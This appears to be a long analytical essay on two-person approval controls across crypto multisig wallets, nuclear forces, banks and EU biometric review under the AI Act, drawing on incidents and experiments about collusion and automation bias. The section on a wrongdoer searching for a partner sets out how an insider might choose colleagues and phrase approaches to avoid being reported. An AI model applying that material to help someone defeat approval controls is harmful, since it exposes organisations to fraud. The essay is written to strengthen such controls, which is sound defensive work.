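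Giving keys to different organisations is probably the strongest separation, since they have different staff and systems. It is hard to maintain, however, because an outside key-holder has to be available whenever the company wants to move money. The obvious solution is to let the company sign on the key-holder's behalf, as the Axie DAO did. Such permissions should lapse automatically after a week or so unless both sides renew them. An outsider may also know too little about the company's business to object to a request, and so sign whatever arrives. The outsider's key still protects against an intruder in the company's systems if the outsider insists on confirming each request by phone.

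### A separate view of the transaction

After the Bybit hack, the security firm Hacken argued that signing devices must clearly display each transaction and end "blind signing", in which signers cannot see what they are approving. The device has to produce that display from the code being signed, because repeating the website's description would have shown Bybit's signers the same false information.

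A Bybit signer who decoded the transaction with an independent program would have seen that it changed control of the wallet, although the website showed a transfer. The signer would then have had to stop the others from approving it. If a wallet needs three of six signatures, a thief can still get them from the other five signers, so any signer's report of a mismatch should freeze the transaction for everyone.

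Drift's signers needed this as well, along with approvals that expire. Chen's *Solana multisig security* explains that an ordinary transaction on Solana, the blockchain Drift uses, is valid only if it refers to one of the 151 most recent entries in a running record. In practice, it expires after about a minute. Drift's attacker removed this time limit by using a legitimate feature designed for signers who cannot all be online together. To act on second thoughts the next day, a signer would have had to know that his signature was still usable. A limit of a day or two would give scattered signers enough time, and any change to the group of signers or the threshold should cancel all pending approvals.

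### Delays and limits

A time delay makes the wallet wait after the last signature before moving the money, so that somebody can cancel. TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, blamed what happened at Drift on the lack of a delay and on the signers being misled, according to The Hacker News (2026). Bybit might have benefited even more from a delay, because anyone with independent software could have read the signed transaction in that time, and a handover of the main wallet is easy to recognise.

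But at Ronin a 24-hour delay would have passed unnoticed, as the first five days after the theft did. A limit on total withdrawals works even when no employee is watching. If the bridge had paid out no more than $10 million a day, the attacker would have taken perhaps $60 million or $70 million before anyone noticed, about a tenth of what was actually stolen.

After the Binance theft, Austin Campbell of the firm Zero Knowledge Group proposed a 24-hour hold on transfers of $1 billion, according to Basis Desk's *Austin Campbell Calls for 24-Hour Clock on Crypto Moves* (2026). The first transfers out of Binance totalled almost $400 million, so none of them would have triggered the hold. A limit on the day's total is harder to avoid by splitting a payment. Changes to the signers, signing threshold or wallet software should be delayed at least as long as the largest transfer, because the attackers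 at Bybit and Drift took control before they moved the money. Changes to the limit itself should have the same delay, or a thief could start by removing it.

### Speed and habit

All of these measures slow honest work. A trading firm may have to move funds within minutes when prices fall, and a company that discovers a flaw in its software can't wait a day to fix it. Similar pressure contributed to the loss at Ronin, where the permission the attacker exploited was first granted to cope with a surge of users. Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* quotes the developers as later admitting that they had made "some trade-offs".

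A company can avoid most of the conflict by keeping a small amount in a fast wallet and the rest in a slow one. Customers then usually get their withdrawals at once, and only refills of the fast wallet have to wait. The company has to predict its needs a day ahead, so customers will occasionally wait when it predicts wrong. Binance's loss shows the risk of keeping billions in fast wallets.

Emergencies usually call for stopping transfers, which can be done quickly and safely. One signer could have the power to freeze a wallet, but reopening it would require several. A malicious or nervous signer could then cause an expensive interruption but couldn't steal anything. The company has to prepare the procedure in advance. Binance lost time during the theft because its staff were still working out how to revoke access.

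Habit is the harder objection, because a signer who has approved 400 correct transfers has learned that checking never turns anything up. A second screen full of code is one more thing to click past. Better displays probably won't fix this on their own. Giving signers less to check seems more promising. Software can treat a transfer as routine only if it goes to one of a short list of company-owned addresses. If that leaves ten unusual requests a year, signers might read them. Every signer then relies on the software and its list, so changes to either need the same approvals and delay as a large transfer.

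A company can also measure the habit by occasionally sending its signers a harmless but wrong transaction and counting how many approve it. The estimate will be rough, because a signer who catches all 20 tests could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%. Sending the same tests to two signers is more informative, because independent signers should rarely miss the same one, and a second signer who always misses the same tests as the first adds no protection.

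## Two-person rules in banks and nuclear forces, and what is known about collusion

None of the wallet thefts is known to have needed a dishonest signer, but nuclear forces and banks have to plan for one. They usually know who their people are and can make sure that two approvals come from two people. The harder problem is that the two may be colluding.

### The nuclear two-person rule

According to the US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), the two-person rule is meant to prevent anyone working alone from making a mistake with a nuclear weapon or doing anything to it without permission. Each team member must be certified under a screening scheme called the Personnel Reliability Program and have completed safety training. They must also know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect promptly when the other member does something wrong.

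Other fields could usefully copy the last requirement, because it excludes anyone who is there only to meet the required headcount. Bybit's signers could not read the code they were approving, so they would not have counted as a team under the Air Force's standard.

Two-person rules rely heavily on physical presence. Some areas are "no-lone zones", where nobody may be alone. An older version of the US Air Force instruction counted it as a violation if a lone person in such a zone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, whether or not he touched it. A company could likewise record an incident whenever one employee could both enter and release a payment, even if no money was missing. Under that rule, Ronin's forgotten permission would have been an incident three months before the theft.

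In missile silos, a launch requires two keys, which President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes as too far apart for one person to turn both within the short time allowed. This is an unusually direct way to check that two approvers are different people. Requiring approval from two accounts is a weaker check, because one person can log in to both.

A two-person rule does not stop two crew members who conspire. Code locks called permissive action links are more useful here. The US Air Force says they prevent anyone from arming or firing a weapon until someone enters an authorised code. If the crew does not already have the code, the conspirators still need a third person, who is elsewhere and whom they may never have met.

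The rule has a narrow emergency exception for immediate threats to people's safety or to the security of the weapon. The instruction explicitly excludes war exercises. A company could likewise list the events that qualify for an exception, rather than leaving the decision to someone under time pressure.

### Two nuclear failures

In August 2007 the Air Force flew six nuclear-tipped missiles across the United States by mistake. Nothing suggests that anyone involved was dishonest. The crews thought the missiles carried no warheads, so a rule about who may be alone with a nuclear weapon was little help.

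The Air Force responded with a 153-page instruction that clarified storage and labelling, AP reported. It also made one munitions officer responsible for custody of the weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that this combined the jobs of accounting for the munitions and acting as their custodian. There is a reason to combine these jobs, despite the apparent conflict with separation of duties. If two people share the job of knowing where something is, each may assume that the other has checked. One person can be responsible for the records even when an act requires two people.

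A cheating scandal in 2014 is closer to collusion. That January, the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their proficiency tests. By the end of the month it had implicated 92 officers, some for cheating and others for knowing about it and not reporting it. According to the Air Force, no weapon was at risk. But these officers had passed the screening, and the tests were meant to show that they knew their jobs well enough to catch each other's mistakes.

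### Entering and releasing a payment

In banks, one employee (often called the maker) enters a payment and another (the checker) releases it. The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, recommended this kind of separation in its 1998 framework for internal controls. It warned against putting one person in charge of both trading and the department that records and settles the trades.

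Software can easily stop one account from both entering and releasing payments, but people accumulate permissions. A clerk who enters payments may be promoted, receive the right to release them, and keep her old right. Banks therefore run access reviews, in which managers compare each person's permissions with their current job. Managers have to check combinations of permissions, because each one may be reasonable alone.

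Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after its Singapore trader Nick Leeson lost £827 million. Leeson ran both the trading and the settlement of his trades, so he needed no accomplice to hide his losses in an account that his own staff maintained. The bank's internal auditors had recommended splitting the roles the year before.

Banks also require people in sensitive jobs to take leave. In 1996 the Federal Reserve advised US banks to keep such employees away for at least two consecutive weeks a year, during which somebody else would do their work and they would have no remote access to the bank's systems. Many frauds need regular attention. A clerk who steals one customer's payment and covers the gap with the next customer's money has to keep doing it, and when she is away her replacement gets the complaints. Leave can break up a conspiracy in the same way, provided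 the two conspirators don't cover for each other.

Punjab National Bank in India seems to have discovered a fraud because of a change of staff. In early 2018 the bank alleged that a deputy manager at a Mumbai branch and a junior colleague had issued about $1.8 billion in unauthorised guarantees. The manager had retired the previous year. When his successors asked a customer for security before issuing a new guarantee, the customer objected that it had never had to provide any. If the allegations are true, two real, correctly identified employees colluded for years, and successors who were not part of the arrangement noticed the problem almost immediately.

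*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of employees defrauding their employers. The 27% of victims that had a policy of job rotation or compulsory leave had a median loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 for the others, and the typical fraud lasted eight months rather than twelve. The comparison is observational, and other controls probably account for part of the difference in losses. Victims with at least 100 employees were more likely than smaller ones to have such a policy (32% compared with 8%), and they were also much more likely to have every other control in the survey.

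### How much do colluders steal?

The ACFE survey also breaks down losses by the number of people involved:

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Mean loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $696,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $1,490,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $2,798,000 |

About half of the cases involved collusion, and the median loss was nearly six times as high with three or more perpetrators as with one. ACFE suggests that colluders do more damage partly because they can get around controls together. That's plausible, but a large theft may also require more people. Executives cause much larger losses than other staff, and they can recruit their subordinates.

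The survey is a poor guide to how common collusion is. ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest fraud he or she had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, so it contains only detected frauds and leans towards large ones. It also doesn't show whether groups are harder to catch than lone fraudsters, because members can cover for each other, or easier, because more people can talk. If investigators caught half of all lone fraudsters but only a fifth of groups, groups would be behind about 71% of frauds, not the 49% in the survey. If groups are easier to catch, the true share is below 49%.

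Not all the accomplices were approvers. Other employees made up 48% of them, vendors 29% and customers 11%. The median loss was higher when the accomplice was a vendor or customer than when it was another employee. A second signature does little to stop a false invoice from a vendor if it looks normal.

Among the perpetrators, 88% had never been charged with or convicted of fraud. This is partly because screening makes people with convictions less likely to be hired. But an employer who has checked for criminal records still cannot assume that the remaining staff are incorruptible.

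### Does a second official stop a bribe?

Requiring two people, known as the "four-eyes principle", is a standard recommendation against corruption. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it with 192 participants in Munich and found that it made corruption more common.

In Schikora's game, a briber could send an official up to 12 units of play money, which tripled before reaching the official. The official could reject the bribe, or accept it and then choose whether to do a favour in return. The favour was worth 16 units to the briber and cost the official 4, while other participants or a charity lost 24. The same people played together for ten rounds, and Schikora paid them real money according to the results.

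In the four-eyes version, two officials had to agree both to accept the bribe and to do the favour. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute, and then either could block the deal.

In this experiment, 25% of possible corrupt deals succeeded with one official. If two officials had decided independently, and everything else had stayed the same, one would expect about 6% (0.25²) to succeed. Instead, adding a second official raised the rate to 47%, or 42% when the officials had to split the bribe.

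Some of what looked like honesty in the lone officials was probably short-sighted greed. They were often tempted to keep the bribe and do nothing for it, which protected the public but discouraged the briber from paying again. Pairs were probably better at working out that returning the favour would earn them more over ten rounds. Schikora also analysed the officials' messages and found that arguments about profit crowded out arguments about the harm to others.

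In the experiment, both officials gained from the bribe and neither risked being caught. An honest official could block a deal but couldn't report it. The experiment shows that the multiplication in the earlier example of independent approvers can fail completely when two people talk to each other and share the proceeds. It doesn't show that banks would be safer with one approver, because a bank's checker can report the maker and risks losing her job if she helps him.

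A later experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch was more encouraging. Two people on the briber's side both had to agree before the bribe was paid. The second person made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Horten (2018) points out in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* that these two people could not communicate, whereas Schikora's officials could. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to communication alone, but the explanation is plausible because two people who can't talk have trouble arranging a conspiracy or reassuring each other about one.

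### Lying together

In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) studied dishonesty with a dice game. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw the report, then rolled another die in private and reported that number. If the reports matched, each player earned that many euros, and if not, both earned nothing. Twenty pairs played twenty rounds each.

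Honest players would match in 16.7% of rounds, but the pairs reported a match in 81.5%, and half of the second players reported one in every round. People who played both roles alone reported matches 55% of the time, so they also lied often, but less than pairs did. According to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, Wouda and colleagues repeated the main version and found a similar but smaller effect.

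When the second player earned a fixed €1 whatever she reported, the share of matches fell to 41.5%. This was still well above the honest rate, so some people will lie solely to benefit a partner. Companies should therefore avoid paying a checker by the number of deals she releases, and ideally exclude her from any bonus that depends on the maker's results.

Nobody asked the second player in this game to verify anything, so she was not a checker. The experiment measures how readily people lie for a shared profit, which is only one part of the decision to approve a false payment. Both experiments also assigned each participant a partner, whereas a real wrongdoer has to find one, which is dangerous because it means asking someone.

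### The search for a partner

*Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* (2025) begins with a bank cashier who wants to swindle his employer but needs a colleague's help. Suppose a share q of his colleagues would help, either by approving the payment or by lending him a login. An honest colleague he asks reports him with probability r, and otherwise refuses and says nothing. He keeps asking until somebody agrees or reports him.

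Each time he asks, there are three possible results:

- The colleague agrees, with probability q.
- The colleague refuses and reports him, with probability (1 − q)r.
- The colleague refuses and keeps quiet, with probability (1 − q)(1 − r), and he moves on to somebody else.

The search ends only when a colleague agrees or reports him, so what matters is how likely agreement is compared with a report. The probability that he finds a partner first is

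q / (q + (1 − q)r)

If q = 0.05 and r = 0.5, this is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.475), or about 9.5%. He will probably be reported within two or three conversations. The calculation assumes that he never runs out of colleagues and that they decide independently. With few colleagues, the chance is slightly lower.

| Chance that an honest colleague reports | q = 0.01 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
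| r = 0.1 | 9.2% | 34.5% | 87.0% |
| r = 0.5 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 57.1% |
| r = 0.9 | 1.1% | 5.5% | 42.6% |

An insider looking for a partner is certain to find one eventually if nobody ever reports him (r = 0), however rare dishonest colleagues are. A workforce that is 99% honest but rarely reports anything is about as vulnerable as one that is 95% honest and reports half the time.

Like those in the other worked examples, these values are invented, and no survey gives a good estimate of q. The value of q can also change for the same person. Somebody who would refuse $1,000 might accept $1 million, or might agree because he is in debt or afraid of his boss.

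### When the wrongdoer chooses

Most people would choose which colleagues to ask. The cashier has worked with some of them for years, and knows who pads their expenses and who is short of money. If 40% of the people he selects would agree, and r is still 0.5, his chance of finding a partner rises from 9.5% to 57%. He can also start with a joke or a hypothetical question, which gives an honest colleague nothing definite to report. If that lowers r to 0.1, his chance rises to 87%.

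*Ethical Free Riding* (Gross, Leib and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when people can choose their partners. Its 372 participants played the dice game with the rolls shown on a screen, so the researchers knew who was lying. In one version, players could ask for a new partner after every three rounds. Liars tended to leave honest partners until they found another liar, and then stayed. In pairs where both lied, players asked to switch only 3.5% of the time.

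Honest people didn't avoid liars either. Honest first players asked to switch partners 46% of the time when the second player had matched none of their three reports, but only 11% of the time when he had matched all three. An honest second player would match all three less than once in 200 tries, so the first players had good reason to suspect a lie. But his lies earned them money, and they could still tell themselves that they had done nothing wrong.

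This suggests that r may be lower. The participants had no way to report anyone, but if people stay with a liar because they profit from him, some would presumably also fail to report him. An honest checker whose department gets a bonus from the maker's deals may refuse to sign anything false but still ask few questions about how the maker does so well.

### Random assignment

Most of the wrongdoer's advantage in this example comes from choosing whom to ask. A bank can remove that advantage by having software pick the checker at random from everyone qualified, after the maker has entered the payment, and without telling the maker who was picked. The wrongdoer's chance then falls back to 9.5% at best, and may be lower because he has to work out whom to approach.

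He might instead recruit an accomplice in advance and wait for the software to pick her. If she is one of 20 checkers, she gets one payment in 20. Suppose honest checkers always refuse a false payment but report it only half the time, and he can keep cancelling and resubmitting it. His chance of success is again 9.5%, because one accomplice among 20 gives q = 0.05. If the same checker keeps the payment after every resubmission, as in the earlier example of code review, his chance falls to 5%. A bank should also look into a maker who cancels many payments.

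Random assignment works badly in a small office. If only two people can check the maker's payments and one is his accomplice, she will be assigned to him half the time. The bank could add checkers from another branch, but they must know enough to recognise a bad payment, because a stranger who approves everything is no better than an accomplice. The Air Force likewise requires that each person can detect a wrong act. The bank can probably train enough people to check routine payments easily, but only a few may be able to spot a problem in a complicated derivatives trade, and they may all know each other.

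Customs services face a similar problem, because an importer may try to have his goods inspected by an official he has bribed. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* notes that World Customs Organisation members adopted a declaration in 2003 recommending separation of functions, rotation of assignments and random allocation of inspections.

### Rotation

Random assignment prevents a wrongdoer from choosing his checker for a particular payment. Rotation limits how long any two people work together. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested rotation in a 30-round bribery game with a small chance that both players would be caught and lose everything. When the computer randomly matched bribers with new officials every round, the average bribe was 43.7% lower than when pairs stayed the same, and bribery caused about two thirds fewer harmful decisions. An official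 who would probably not meet the same briber in the next round had less reason to return his favour.

Other studies found weaker effects from rotation. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed to reciprocate a bribe. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, though officials accepted fewer of them. When Gross and colleagues made players change partners every three rounds, only 9% of lies earned the maximum, compared with 38% in permanent pairs. But players still lied, and their total gains were only 15% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rotation seems to make it harder for dishonest people to coordinate, but does not seem to make them more honest.

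Rotation is also expensive. Abbink points out that rotating officials need more training and have to cover a wider range of work. A newcomer may also miss errors an experienced checker would have caught. One compromise is to leave people in their jobs but keep changing who checks whom, which separates established pairs without losing expertise. Compulsory leave is a cheaper substitute, because it lets someone new see the work for two weeks a year.

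### Making it safe to report

Reporting matters in every version of the example. If honest colleagues report one approach in ten, raising that rate to one in two cuts the wrongdoer's chance of finding a partner from 34.5% to 9.5%. Raising it further, to nine in ten, cuts the chance only to 5.5%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from increasing reporting in workplaces where it is rare. Reporting may have a larger effect by deterring wrongdoers from approaching anyone at all, since few people would look for a partner if they expected to be reported.

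Some experimental evidence supports this. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports a bribery experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Participants paid substantially fewer bribes when a monitor was present, which the researchers attribute to the expectation that the monitor would expose them. In the ACFE survey, tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as any other method, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

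The evidence that training makes employees more likely to report fraud is weaker than ACFE's claim suggests. ACFE states that employees with fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the victim organisations trained their employees. After allowing for this, a fraud at an organisation with training was only about 1.2 times as likely to be exposed by an employee's tip. Training may well have other benefits, but this figure is not a good reason to expect it to increase r much.

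Reducing the risk an honest colleague takes by reporting seems more promising. She needs a way to report that bypasses both the maker and their shared manager, and some protection if the person she reports is senior to her. She should also be able to report a strange joke or question without proving that it was an invitation to steal. Otherwise a careful wrongdoer can approach ten people without saying anything that seems worth reporting to any one of them, though ten such reports together would be very suspicious.

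Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and an employee who can ruin a colleague with an anonymous message has a lot of power over him. A bank can limit the damage by treating a first report as a reason to recheck the person's recent payments rather than as a finding against him. Someone outside the department should do the recheck, and doesn't need to know who made the report. If the payments are genuine, the documents will usually clear him before he hears about the report.

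## The European rule that two people confirm a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bars organisations that use certain recognition systems from acting on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Banks and nuclear forces require two people partly because one of them might be a criminal, but hardly anyone checking whether a computer has recognised the right face has a reason to cheat. The danger is honest error rather than collusion, so the second person is less useful the more often they make the same mistakes as the first.

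### Which systems and which uses

The rule covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their face, voice or another bodily feature with a database. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the examples of matching a burglary suspect's face from a private security camera against a database and finding public figures in a broadcaster's archive. Unlocking a phone or logging in to a bank does not count, so the rule does not apply to the face checks that employers and banks use to identify their own approvers.

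The boundary is odd in places. If a stadium uses its cameras after a fight to identify the people involved, two reviewers must confirm each match. But the Commission treats face recognition at the gate to keep out banned fans as access control, because people have to step in front of the camera to get in. The rule therefore doesn't require a second reviewer when the system at the gate misidentifies a fan.

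The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires both people to be "natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority". A natural person is a human being, so an AI model cannot be either of them. The duty falls first on the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must either build in measures that enforce the rule or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to implement.

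The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force therefore can't waive the second reviewer because it is short of staff, but a national parliament could do so for every force in the country. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation. The argument for the exception is that an officer may have only minutes to stop a suspect, and a small border post may have one trained person on duty at night. Even where the exception applies, the Act separately bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based on the system's output alone.

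### A date in December 2027

The two-person rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rule to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment did not change the rule's wording.

The rule will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If one unit was sold before the deadline, the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. A shopping centre could therefore buy an unchanged older model in 2029 and act on its matches without a second reviewer, provided data-protection law let it use face recognition at all.

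### What the log has to prove

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified the results, and to record the database searched and the image or other input that led to the match. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, part of the Act's preamble, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and an automatic record of the separate verifications could be enough.

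| Question | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a living human? | Natural persons | How to tell a person from a script that presses "confirm" |
| Is it the named person? | A log that identifies the reviewers | How reviewers prove their identity when they log in |
| Are they different people? | At least two | How to detect one person using two accounts |
| Do they decide independently? | Separate verification | Whether the second reviewer sees the first one's answer, the system's score or the advice of the same AI model |

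If one employee confirms a match from his own account and then from a colleague's, the log will show confirmations by two people. Someone who checks the timestamps might detect this, since two confirmations four seconds apart are unlikely to be two careful comparisons.

Official guidance does not yet fill these gaps. The European Commission released draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later documents. They are also not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

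Technical standards will probably matter more. A draft on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate clauses on the independence and competence of people who review biometric matches, on technical measures to prevent unreviewed results, and on testing for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A companion draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause on the people involved in the review. Both drafts may still change. The final versions will be voluntary, but if the EU formally adopts one as a reference for the Act, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply.

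A regulator may still struggle to tell whether the second review is real. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts human oversight with matters such as documentation and cybersecurity, for which inspectors can set thresholds and use checklists. An inspector can easily check that the log holds two names, but this is weak evidence that the second person looked at the photographs.

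### Two nurses and one calculation

Nurses in many hospitals must have a colleague check certain medicines before giving them. Nurses have good reason to want the check to work, so hospitals are a good place to see what effect a two-person rule has when people are honest.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021) sent observers to follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer then compared the observations with the medical records to find errors, without knowing which doses the nurses had double-checked.

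A second check was compulsory for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses did it independently for 36 of them (1%). For 92.5% the check was "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose she had just worked out. The remaining 6.5% got an incomplete check or none. Where the check was compulsory, doses that got one were not significantly less likely to involve an error (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

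Where checking was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. People may think harder about a check they have asked for, or careful nurses may ask for more checks. The study found only 36 independent checks, too few to test whether they work. It does show that making a second check compulsory can result in almost no independent checks.

Other hospital evidence is mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* links double-checking with a 30% lower risk of missed doses, but also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most of the studies in that review did not establish whether the checks were independent.

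If a biometric reviewer turns to the next desk and asks, "This is him, isn't it?", he has primed his colleague in the same way, but the log would still record two verifications.

### How hard it is to compare faces

Matching strangers to photographs is hard, even for people who do it at work. White and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and did no better than students.

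In a 2015 experiment, White and colleagues tested people on lists of similar faces that software had picked from a large passport database, a task close to the one the AI Act covers. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did about as badly, while specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. Years in the job therefore seem to be poor evidence of "competence" under Article 14(5), which should mean a measured score on a difficult test.

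If two reviewers each accept 14% of false matches independently, about 2% will get past both (0.14²). But some false matches are harder to spot than others. Suppose 80% are easy and each reviewer accepts 2.5% of those, while 20% are close lookalikes and each reviewer accepts 60% of those. Each reviewer still accepts 14% overall, but about 7% of false matches now get past both (0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.6²), more than three times the simple estimate. This happens even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because the lookalike's face misleads them both and so acts as the common cause in the earlier formula.

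Searching a large database makes this worse, because the software picks out the most similar strangers among perhaps millions of people. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, a computer search produced the fingerprints of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as a possible match for a print found on a bag of detonators. An FBI examiner identified the print as his, and two more examiners and a court-appointed outside expert confirmed it. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police matched the print to another man. All four experts had made an honest mistake. The prints were unusually similar, and the later examiners knew that somebody had already declared a match.

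In four experiments, Dowsett and Burton (2015) found that pairs working together compared faces more accurately than individuals. Pairs usually did as well as their better member, although on difficult comparisons both members improved. These pairs could talk, whereas if reviewers are kept completely separate, the weaker one never hears why the stronger one has doubts. It seems best for each reviewer to record an answer alone and then discuss any disagreements, with both the first and final answers kept in the log.

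### Following the machine

A person reviewing a biometric match also knows from the start that the system proposed it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers first saw a decision of "same" or "different", attributed to either a computer or a person. The label shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale. It changed their threshold for calling a pair a match, but not how well they distinguished pairs showing the same person from pairs showing different people.

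The effect was the same size whether the label came from a computer or a person, even though the volunteers trusted people less than computers. So hiding the software's verdict from the second reviewer does little good if he can still see the first reviewer's.

The order of a candidate list can influence even expert examiners. Dror and colleagues (2012) inserted 3,680 computer-generated lists of possible matches into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied where the true match appeared. The examiners were more likely to wrongly identify a print near the top of the list, even when the right print was further down.

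Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how much an AI system's suggestions can sway reviewers. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggested rating was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Two inexperienced reviewers who see the same wrong suggestion are therefore far from independent of each other.

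### When both reviewers ask an AI

Article 14(5) does not prevent a reviewer from asking a general-purpose AI model for a second opinion. If the reviewer shows the model both photographs and follows its advice to confirm the match, the log will still record confirmation by a natural person. If the second reviewer consults the same model and also follows its advice, the two confirmations reflect roughly one judgement.

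Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The models are now more than a year old and the tasks did not involve faces, so the 60% won't carry over exactly. But better models may well make fewer mistakes and have a larger proportion of them in common.

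Some people who are paid for their own judgement hand the work to AI. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) hired 44 online workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that between 33% and 46% of them had used a language model. In a later experiment by the same group, about 30% of workers used one when they weren't told not to. Asking workers not to use one and blocking copy and paste cut that share roughly in half.

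Scientific peer review is a closer comparison, since conferences ask several experts to assess each paper because they want separate opinions. Liang and colleagues (2024) estimated that AI had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. In November 2025 Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, classified 21% of the reviews for one large conference, ICLR, as entirely AI-generated. If that figure is right and such reviews were spread at random, about one in five papers with four reviews had at least two written entirely by AI. Similar reliance on AI by a biometric reviewer would be harder to spot, because clicking "confirm" leaves no text for a detector to examine.

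### Blind second review

The software can hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has recorded his own. Some of the best evidence that this kind of blind review catches errors comes from Ulery and colleagues (2011), who gave 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of the comparisons where the prints came from different people, and missed 7.5% of true matches. The researchers checked these errors against other examiners' judgments of the same pairs and found that blind review would have caught every false match and most of the missed ones. Only five examiners had made a false match, so the finding about false matches rests on very few errors.

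Hiding one reviewer's answer from the other has little downside when the task is to compare two photographs. Requiring both to confirm a match has a larger one, because it loses more true matches. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of true matches, the rule loses 19% of them. A third reviewer who settles disagreements would reduce that to about 3%, but would also raise the share of false matches that get through from 2% to about 5%. The false-match figures assume the 14% error rate and ignore lookalikes.

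The wording of Article 14(5) seems to allow this, because two people have still confirmed the match. It also sets no limit on how many people the deployer may ask. If a deployer put each match to ten such reviewers and acted whenever any two confirmed it, it would accept 42% of the false matches. A sensible procedure would fix the number of reviewers in advance and keep a record of every refusal.

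### Withheld scores and planted cases

The deployer can also withhold the system's score and ranking until each reviewer has answered. The score is still useful, however. Phillips and colleagues (2018) tested facial examiners and recognition software on 20 difficult pairs of faces. Combining one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's rating gave more accurate results than combining two examiners' ratings. The score is most useful when combined with a human judgment made independently of it, so the system could reveal its score after the reviewers answer and send strong disagreements to a specialist. This takes more time, and reviewers may resent having to work without a score that the system has already calculated.

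A reviewer who isn't shown the score still knows that the system proposed the match. The deployer can help by adding some pairs of lookalikes to the cases under review, so that the reviewer can no longer assume every pair is there because it is probably right.

Planted lookalikes also counter boredom. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In biometric review, the rare target is the false match, so a more accurate system could make reviewers worse at catching its remaining errors. Planting lookalikes gives reviewers more false matches to find. If lookalikes make up a tenth of what reviewers see, the workload rises by about 11%.

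The planted pairs have to be difficult, because easy ones would only test whether the reviewer is paying attention. Some should be pairs that popular AI models get wrong. If both reviewers get those wrong and the rest right, they are probably asking a model. A deployer could then allow only one of them to use AI, although the unaided reviewer may be less accurate.

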